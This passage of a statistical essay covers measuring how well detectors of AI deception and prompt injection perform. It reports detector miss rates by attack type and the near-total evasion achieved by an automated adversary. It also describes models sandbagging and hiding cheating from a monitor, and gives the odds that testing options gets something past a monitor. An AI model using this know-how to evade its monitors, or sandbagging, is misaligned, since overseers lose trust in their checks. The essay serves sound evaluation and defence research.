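When another classifier selects the cases, the direction of the bias depends on how the two classifiers are related. In Cook's simulations, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.83 appeared to have an AUROC of 0.94 when a strong but uncorrelated classifier had chosen the cases, and 0.68 when the correlation between the two was 0.5. The uncorrelated selector raises the apparent AUROC, even though it does not use the scores under test, because the two scores together almost determine whether a case is positive in that simulation.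 A negative that the selector ranks highly therefore usually has a very low score on the other classifier and is easy to rank.

Cook's correction assumes that the score and an unobserved tendency to be positive follow a joint normal distribution. It estimates their correlation from the labelled cases, the scores of the unlabelled cases and a model of the selection process, then draws the curve that correlation implies. For the wines it gave 0.81, close to the true 0.83. In the simulation that had shown 0.68, it averaged 0.78 but varied a lot between runs. When the selecting classifier's scores were also available, a version of the method recovered 0.83 almost exactly, so a team should keep the scores of whatever system selected its cases. Cook's simulations used 500 labelled cases at a time, so the method is unlikely to be reliable with 30 positives.

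These results concern selection that affects positives and negatives alike. In the worked example, nobody chose the negatives by their scores. If selection favours high-scoring positives and does not affect the negatives, both the detection rate and the AUROC will be too high.

### The transcript-scanner study

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, faced most of these problems at once and published the counts. They built detectors of flawed evaluation runs, called scanners. Each scanner is a language model instructed to read the transcript of an AI agent's attempt at a benchmark task and grade it from 0 to 3 for one kind of flaw. A grade of 2 or more counts as a flag. The four flaws were access to the correct answer, broken tools, unclear answer format requirements, and guessable answers.

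Few of the transcripts they collected for development had clear violations, so they made synthetic cases, for example by adding the correct solution to the agent's instructions, and used these to improve the scanners' prompts. They excluded all synthetic cases from the performance figures.

Once the scanners were final, human graders checked 742 transcripts from the test set. A random sample would have contained few violations, so Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This sample deliberately over-represents violations that the scanners caught, but the sampling rates are known, so weighting can correct for it. Each transcript's weight is the number of flagged or unflagged transcripts in its benchmark, whichever group it belongs to, divided by the number graders read from that group. If graders read 25 of a benchmark's 200 unflagged transcripts,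 a violation among those 25 counts as eight.

The table gives results for the scanner based on GPT-5.4. The last column is the selection ratio that the weighting implies, found by dividing the odds from the raw counts by the odds from the weighted rate.

| Flaw | Confirmed violations caught | Raw rate | Weighted rate (95% interval) | Implied selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% (58%–84%) | 2.2 |
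| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% (13%–51%) | 7 |
| Guessable answers | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% (80%–100%) | 1.4 |
| Broken tools | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% (42%–100%) | 3.2 |

Two of the raw rates happen to match the worked example. The scanner caught nine of ten tool failures, but its weighted rate was 74% because the one miss represented several others among transcripts nobody read. For unclear formats, the raw rate was 70% (14 of 20) and the weighted rate was 25%. An interval calculated from 14 of 20 would run from 48% to 85%, which excludes the weighted estimate.

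The weighting is sound, but it makes the result depend on a few heavily weighted misses. The interval for tool failures runs up to 100% even though graders confirmed a miss, probably because some bootstrap samples left out the only miss. Mohl and colleagues had hoped for 100 confirmed violations per flaw and got between 10 and 62.

The effect of showing graders the scanners' output is harder to judge. A grader who reads the scanner's argument for a violation may accept a doubtful flag, which adds to the count of detected violations. If the grader sees that the scanner found nothing, they may read less carefully and overlook a violation, which lowers the count of missed ones. Both effects raise the measured detection rate, and weighting cannot correct them because it adjusts for which transcripts people read, not how they labelled them.

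Graders labeled the development set without seeing the scanners' output. On that set, the same scanner caught 17 of 32 cases of access to the answer (53%), compared with a weighted 70% on the test set. Developers had tuned the prompts on the development cases, which should have made the development score higher, so the gap is consistent with the scanners' output having influenced the test-set graders. But most of the benchmarks differed between the two sets, and the intervals overlap. For unclear formats, the rates were nearly the same, at 4 of 18 (22%) on the development set and 25% on the test set.

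The graders rejected 46 of the 55 tool-failure flags they checked, so they did not simply defer to the scanners. Mohl and colleagues also report that some real flaws were difficult or impossible for people to find unaided. Graders working blind would label such a case negative, so a correct flag would count as a false alarm. The 53% may therefore be too low, just as the 70% may be too high. Graders could record one verdict without the output and then another with it, which would measure the output's influence directly but take some extra time.

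### Auditing the unflagged cases

The most reliable way to learn what a detector misses is to read a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. Suppose a company runs its detector on a month of conversations and 100,000 go unflagged. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and confirm 21 positives. The team then reads a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations and finds no positives.

This sounds reassuring, but with no positives in 1,000, the exact form of the rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.299%, with 95% confidence. In 100,000 conversations that is about 299 missed positives. The detection rate could be as low as

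$$\frac{21}{21+299}=6.6\%,$$

or about 7%. It could also be 100%. The audit shows that positives are rare among unflagged conversations, but the detector's 21 catches are also rare, and the audit is too small to compare the two. To support a claim that the detector catches at least half, the team would have to limit the missed positives to 21. That takes nearly 13,000 conversations without a single positive, about an eighth of the whole pool.

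Finding one positive in the 1,000 would change the picture considerably. The team would estimate 100 missed positives and a detection rate of 17%.

If reviewers recognise only 80% of the positives they read, the limit rises from 299 to about 374, and the lowest plausible detection rate falls to about 5%. Mohl and colleagues allow for missed violations when planning how many transcripts to check. To show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a violation, they need to check about 60 transcripts and find no violations if the graders are perfect, 75 if the graders notice 80% of violations, and 120 if they use a scanner that notices half.

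Missed positives are most likely to be found just below the threshold, but reading conversations there reveals little about positives that the detector scored as harmless. Suppose the team reads the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and finds six positives, then reads a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and finds none. It can study the six misses and could lower its threshold to catch similar ones. The best estimate of the detection rate is 21 of 27, or 78%, but the lower limit is still about 7% because up to 296 positives may remain among those 99,000.

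An audit therefore works best where positives are fairly common, such as in a high-risk group of conversations. When positives are very rare, a team may be able to say only that missed positives make up less than 0.3% of unflagged cases. That can be useful because it puts an upper limit on the remaining harm, even if the detection rate is still largely unknown.

### Synthetic positives as a substitute

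A team can avoid bias from how positives are found by making its own positives. It knows about every one, whether or not the detector catches it, so the selection ratio is 1. But the detection rate then describes only the cases the team thought of and managed to produce.

In the scanner study, the detection rate depended heavily on how the positive cases were produced. Mohl and colleagues secretly gave agents the correct solution, so all those runs were contaminated, but the transcripts rarely showed it clearly. Agents often did the task honestly and sometimes failed with their own solution. When the instructions told agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it online, the scanners flagged almost every case, but these cases were much less realistic. A developer could therefore get nearly any detection rate by choosing how many cases of each kind to include.

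Pooling synthetic and natural positives can hide a detector's weaker performance on the natural ones. If a detector caught 21 of a team's 30 natural positives (70%) and all 30 easy synthetic positives that the team added, the pooled result would be 51 of 60, or 85%, with an interval from 74% to 92%. That interval is narrower than the one for the natural positives alone, and it excludes the 70% measured on them. A report should give synthetic results their own row and describe how the team made the synthetic positives.

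Tests on synthetic cases are good for finding failures. A detector that misses blatant synthetic lies is unlikely to catch subtle real ones, and testing it on progressively harder cases can show where it stops working. For strategic deception, where researchers lack natural examples they can label confidently, such tests may provide most of the available evidence.

Synthetic positives can also help measure the selection ratio. The National Research Council suggested sending trained actors into real polygraph examinations, some of them instructed to deceive. A team could likewise plant 100 synthetic positives in the stream of conversations that its reviewers handle, without telling them which ones. Suppose the detector catches 50, and the company's usual procedures find 40 of those 50 but only eight of the 50 that the detector misses. The selection ratio is 0.80/0.16 = 5, and the logarithmic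 method for ratios gives an interval from 2.6 to 9.6. Correcting 21 of 30 with a ratio of 5 gives a detection rate of 32%, and the ends of the interval give 47% and 20%. This assumes that the usual procedures are as likely to find planted positives as natural ones. If the planted lies are more blatant, reviewers will notice more of those that the detector missed, and the estimated ratio will be too low.

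## When an opponent chooses the positive cases

Every interval so far assumes that the known positives and those encountered in use are random draws from the same population. An opponent breaks this assumption by choosing cases because the detector misses them. Collecting more known positives does not solve the problem. If a detector caught 9,000 of 10,000, the Wilson interval would run from 89.4% to 90.6%, but the detector could still catch nothing in use if an opponent used only cases like the 1,000 it missed. Widening the interval does not help either, because the detection rate against an opponent could be as low as 0%.

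### How much the opponent knows

Suppose an opponent can choose among 20 cases that would serve the same purpose, and the detector catches each one independently with probability 0.9. How far the opponent can lower the detection rate depends on what they can find out about the detector.

If an opponent knows nothing about the detector, the detector catches the option they choose 90% of the time. The usual interval still applies if the options resemble the known positives.

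An opponent who knows the type of detector can make an informed guess about which options would escape it. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of the options that would escape and 80% of those that would not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds that an option escapes start at 1 to 9. If the opponent picks an option guessed to escape, the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 69%.

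An opponent who can test options against the detector doesn't need to guess. The detector catches all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰ = 12%, so the chance that at least one escapes is

$$1-0.9^{20}=88\%.$$

The detector therefore stops this opponent only 12% of the time, even though it still detects a random option 90% of the time. The table gives the chance of at least one escape for other numbers.

| Options tested | Detection rate 70% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
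|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

To stop 90% of opponents who can test 20 options, the detector would have to catch 99.5% of individual options. A team would need 569 independent positives without a miss to support that claim.

An opponent selects from many possible results, as a developer does when searching for a flattering data split, but keeps the worst result for the detector instead of the best. The opponent's choice changes how many positives the detector catches in use, whereas the developer's changes only the published figure.

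Knowing how a detector works and being able to test it are separate advantages. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems also separates attackers' knowledge from their capabilities. Someone who can submit cases and see the verdicts needs no other knowledge to find a case the detector misses.

The selection can also be unintentional. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags its output, training favours outputs that the monitor misses. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites early evidence that applying such penalties to a model's written reasoning produces cheating that the reasoning conceals.

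### The worst case instead of the average

In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2006), Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon pointed out that the usual tests of network intrusion detectors assume intruders behave the same before and after someone installs a detector. They proposed choosing the system that performs best against the worst type of attack, rather than best on average.

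Their model limits what the intruder can do. With probability up to *β*, the intruder can produce an attack that the detector is certain to miss, and the detector catches the other attacks at its usual rate *D*. The intruder can also provoke false alarms on up to a share *α* of harmless events. In the worst case, the detection rate and false-alarm rate become

$$D(1-\beta)\quad\text{and}\quad \alpha+F(1-\alpha).$$

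If *β* is 0.2 and *α* is 0.01, the headline true positive rate falls from 90% to 72% and the false positive rate rises from 2% to 3%. The positive likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 24.

The worst case can also change which of two detectors looks better. If one detector catches 90% of ordinary attacks but intruders can evade it half the time, it catches 45% in the worst case. If another catches 75% but intruders can evade it only a tenth of the time, it catches about 68%. Cárdenas and colleagues admit that limits such as *β* are not easy to estimate, and ordinary test positives provide no information about them.

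A worst-case figure therefore needs a description of the opponent. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, list what an evaluation should state, including the opponent's information, capabilities and goal, and the assumptions behind the model. In one of their examples, the attacker can change only how often attacks happen. The detector is poor, with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. If the operator acts on a random 80% of alarms and ignores the rest, the chance of a wrong decision is 40% however often attacks happen. This guarantee fails if the attacker can also change the detection rate.

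Cárdenas and Baras also consider the opponent's goal. Assuming an opponent who tries to make the detector's score as bad as possible gives a lower limit on performance against any opponent with the same capabilities. That limit may be too pessimistic, since a spammer wants to deliver mail and has no interest in the filter's score. Modelling the spammer's goal is more realistic, but the detector can do worse than predicted if the model is wrong about that goal.

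### Reporting the weakest group

A team can apply the worst-case idea to its own test by grouping the known positives and reporting the lowest group detection rate beside the average. In the worked example, suppose again that each of the five sources supplied six positives and the detector caught 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1 of them. The average detection rate is 70%, but the lowest is 17%.

The lowest rate is biased downwards, however. Suppose the true rate is 70% for every source. A source with six cases then shows three or fewer catches with probability 25.6%, so the chance that at least one of the five does is

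$$1-(1-0.256)^5=77\%.$$

On average the weakest source would show a rate of 48%, even though no source is harder than the others. The bias is worse when some groups are small, because their rates vary most. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of medical prediction model across groups of patients, and its largest estimated gap came from a group whose estimate was very uncertain.

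Intervals that are valid for all groups at once solve this problem. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for the 20 splits, divides the 5% error rate by the number of groups, so each of the five sources gets a 99% interval. The correction relies on each interval keeping its stated coverage, so the table uses Clopper-Pearson intervals.

| Caught | Separate 95% interval | Interval valid for all five sources |
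|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 54%–100% | 41%–100% |
| 5 of 6 | 36%–100% | 25%–100% |
| 3 of 6 | 12%–88% | 7%–93% |
| 1 of 6 | 0%–64% | 0%–75% |

The evidence that the weakest source's cases are harder than average is borderline. Its separate interval excludes 70%, but its corrected interval includes 70%. If all five sources had a true rate of 70%, at least one would have one catch or none about 5% of the time.

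In the simulations of *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), ordinary 95% lower bounds for a selected group of patients, with no correction for the selection, held only 87% to 92% of the time, and the estimates were too high. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) adjusts its significance tests for the number of groups but gives each group an ordinary 95% Wilson interval, so a reader who picks out the lowest group should treat its interval as too narrow. *meval* (2025), a software package for comparing groups, lets users set a minimum group size, which removes the groups with the most erratic estimates but does not correct for selection among the rest.

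The team can report a minimum detection rate that applies to every source without correcting for the number of sources. It can compute an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound for each of the five sources and report the lowest. The bound for the source with the lowest true detection rate is too high at most 5% of the time, and the reported bound cannot be higher than that one.

Six positives per source are too few to give a useful lower bound on the detection rate for the weakest source. In the worked example, that bound is 1%. Even if the detector had caught all 30 positives, the bound would be only 61%, compared with 90% for the pooled rate. To support a claim of at least 80% for every source, the detector would need to catch 14 out of 14 positives from each.

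The detector could do worse on a new source than on its weakest known group. If a sixth source came from the same supply as the first five, it would have a one-in-six chance of being harder to detect than all of them. An opponent who looks for a harder source can find one more often than that.

### A prompt-injection study with changed attacks

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measa how much the detection rates of three publicly released prompt injection detectors vary between types of attack. For each detector, the paper sets the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one data set, then keeps it fixed for four types of attack. Jailbreaks try to talk a model out of its safety rules. Direct injections arrive as a prompt. In the other two types, the attack sits inside a document, where it either adds harmful content such as a scam or changes what the model does without adding anything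 harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed, with bootstrap intervals.

| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 jailbreaks | 14% (10%–17%) | 1% (0.3%–2%) | 8% (6%–11%) |
| 263 direct injections | 55% (48%–61%) | 53% (47%–59%) | 84% (79%–88%) |
| 60 in documents, harmful content | 65% (53%–77%) | 22% (12%–33%) | 90% (82%–97%) |
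| 150 in documents, changed behaviour | 69% (62%–77%) | 69% (62%–77%) | 97% (93%–99%) |

A team that tested the larger Prompt-Guard-2 only on jailbreaks would report that it caught 392 of 396, with a Wilson interval from 97% to 99.6%. At the same threshold, it caught only 46 of the 150 attacks in the last row, or 31%. Pooling all 869 attacks gives a detection rate of 70%, but that rate depends on how many attacks of each type the test included. An opponent who used only the type in the last row would face a detection rate of 31%.

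With this many attacks per type, correcting for having picked the weakest type changes little. An interval for the 31% that is valid for all four types at once runs from about 22% to 41%, so chance clearly does not explain this weakness.

ProtectAI-v2's false alarm rate also changed, from 1% on harmless prompts in the data used to set its threshold to 40% on harmless documents. Its positive likelihood ratio was 45 for direct injections, the same as in the worked example. For the attacks in the last row it was 0.8, so a flag slightly lowered the probability that the input was an attack.

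Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. He calls this severity and defines it as one minus the attack probability the detector assigned, averaged over the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever he reported it. These high values follow largely from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than about 0.97, which makes it less informative than the miss rates.

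Biswas sensibly gave neither the severity nor an interval for it when a detector missed fewer than ten attacks of a type. Severity averages over misses alone, so the number of misses is the right number to check. He therefore left out the severity for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on jailbreaks, where it missed only four of 396 attacks, but still published its miss rate, since that rate uses all 396. The worked example has one miss in the headline split and nine in all 30 positives, too few in either case to support a claim about what the missed cases have in common.

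These attacks came from existing public collections. When an automated adversary altered attacks to get them past the detectors, the miss rate was close to 100%, even though the adversary had no access to the detectors' internal workings.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Detection can fall sharply on a new type of case even when no opponent selects it. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples of lies and honest answers. They used half of the lie types to train versions of Google's Gemma models to answer whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but was only between 0.70 and 0.75 on the rest.

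Each training run used about 5,000 examples, so a lack of positives does not explain the gap. A narrow interval around 0.95 would have misled anyone who expected new kinds of lies. Hopkins and colleagues found that the detectors transferred mainly between settings that looked alike on the surface. Detectors trained on other lies barely detected sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability or underperforms on purpose.

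Doubtful labels may explain part of the gap. When a second model rechecked the suspected lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. A detector can learn the labelling quirks of the lie types it trains on, which would raise its score on those types only. The result also applies to this way of training detectors, not to lie detection in general. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no extra training.

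A contest in July 2026 came closer to a test with real opponents. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) describes how nine teams built data sets of lies for other teams' detectors to find. EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, has published its results on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The organisers' baseline, a language model that read the conversations, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on Iris but only 0.56 on Notus, little better than guessing. Its overall average of 0.76 is therefore a poor summary of its performance on either set.

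EleutherAI's best detector averaged 0.99 on Iris and 0.90 on Notus. These scores probably overstate its performance on new lies, because the group tried about 290 variants of its detectors and could submit one every half hour. When EleutherAI wrote its account, the organisers had not yet announced the final ranking, which uses unseen data.

After the contest, EleutherAI tested five probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) on a wider collection of 28 data sets. Each probe worked very well on some data sets, but on at least one it gave lies significantly lower scores than honest statements. Without a correction for the number of data sets, a probe with no signal would show at least one such reversal about half the time. Chance is unlikely to explain every reversal, but it is a reason to report the results for all the data sets together.

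The contest results also show a drawback of ranking detectors by their weakest group alone. A baseline that asked the model to assess its own answers had an AUROC close to 0.5 almost everywhere, with a minimum of 0.47. A baseline probe reached 0.95 for one model on Iris but had a minimum of 0.46. Ranking by the minimum would put the self-assessment baseline ahead of the probe, which works in some settings, because of a difference small enough to be chance.

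Some detectors do transfer to new settings. *Among us* trained probes on examples where a model was told to be dishonest, then tested them on lies that models told in a social deduction game. AUROC was consistently above 0.95, but nobody had chosen those lies to evade the probes.

Jordan and Joseph describe a game in which one team built five models and made some of them sandbag, and a second team had to identify which. The second team classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models further. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show how badly the methods failed.

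### What limits an opponent

The 88% chance of an escape assumes 20 independent options, any of which would suit the opponent. Real options are often variations on one idea, so the detector tends to catch all of them or none. If their correlation were 0.5, as in earlier examples, a beta-binomial model would lower the chance of an escape to 31%.

An option has to work as well as escape detection. When Biswas ran the document attacks on a small language model with no other defence, 41% succeeded. If each of 20 options escapes with probability 0.1 and works with probability 0.41, the chance that at least one does both is 57%. This calculation assumes that escaping and working are independent. His results are consistent with that, because the attacks the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

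An opponent who tests options may risk being blocked. If the operator blocks an account after its first flag, the opponent has only a 10% chance of escaping detection before the block. If the operator waits for the third flag, the opponent gets at least three attempts, and the chance rises to over 27%. These limits don't apply if the opponent can open new accounts or test a private copy of the detector. Anyone can test private copies of the three detectors that Biswas studied.

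Partial knowledge can also work against the opponent. Biswas applied one change, meant to mislead a language model acting as a detector, to about 210 attacks. That detector's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. On the same attacks, the miss rate of the larger Prompt-Guard-2, which works differently, fell from 56% to 4%. An opponent who guesses the wrong type of detector may therefore make detection easier.

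A detector can look worse than it is in ordinary use when testers build the positive cases to be hard. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* called for data sets of lies that would be hard for current methods to identify. If testers kept every case a detector missed but only a fifth of those it caught, the selection ratio would be 0.2 and a true detection rate of 90% would appear as 64%. If they kept only the misses, the measured rate would be 0%. Such a set also puts the detector used to select the cases at a disadvantage against newer ones, because the testers favored cases that it missed.

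Finally, a detector's flags can remain informative even when it misses most attacks. Biswas tested a language model as a fourth detector on the attacks that change a model's behaviour. The published rates imply that it caught 29 of 149 attacks and flagged one of 778 harmless documents. Its positive likelihood ratio was about 150, with an interval from 21 to 1,100, and its negative ratio was 0.81. A flag was therefore strong evidence of an attack, while a missing flag lowered the odds by only a fifth. Flags are this informative only if false alarms stay rare, which they did not for ProtectAI-v2.

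### What a report may still claim

Evaluators can still report the ordinary interval if they state which cases it covers. For example, they can write that "the detector caught 21 of 30 positives from these five sources", which remains true whatever opponents do later. That result does not support a claim that the detector "catches 70% of deception" if the deceiver can adapt.

Results for the weakest group are better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught between 22% and 41% of its hardest type of attack, so its detection rate against an opponent who can use that type is at most about 41%. If it had caught nearly every attack of all four types, an opponent could still have found a fifth type that it missed.

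To make a claim about opponents as a group, the team has to test the detector against opponents and count each one as a single case. Suppose five independent testers each try 20 options against the detector, see every verdict, and find no escape. As in red-team tests, the detector has then succeeded in five cases out of five, not a hundred out of a hundred. With 95% confidence, at most 45% of similar testers would find an escape with 20 attempts each, which is a weak claim, but one about opponents as a group.

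*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants recommended training models specifically to get past a monitor and describing the monitor as robust to that particular test, rather than as having passed or failed. The description should include how many opponents tried, what they knew about the detector, how many attempts each had and whether they could see its verdicts, because changing any of these could change the result.
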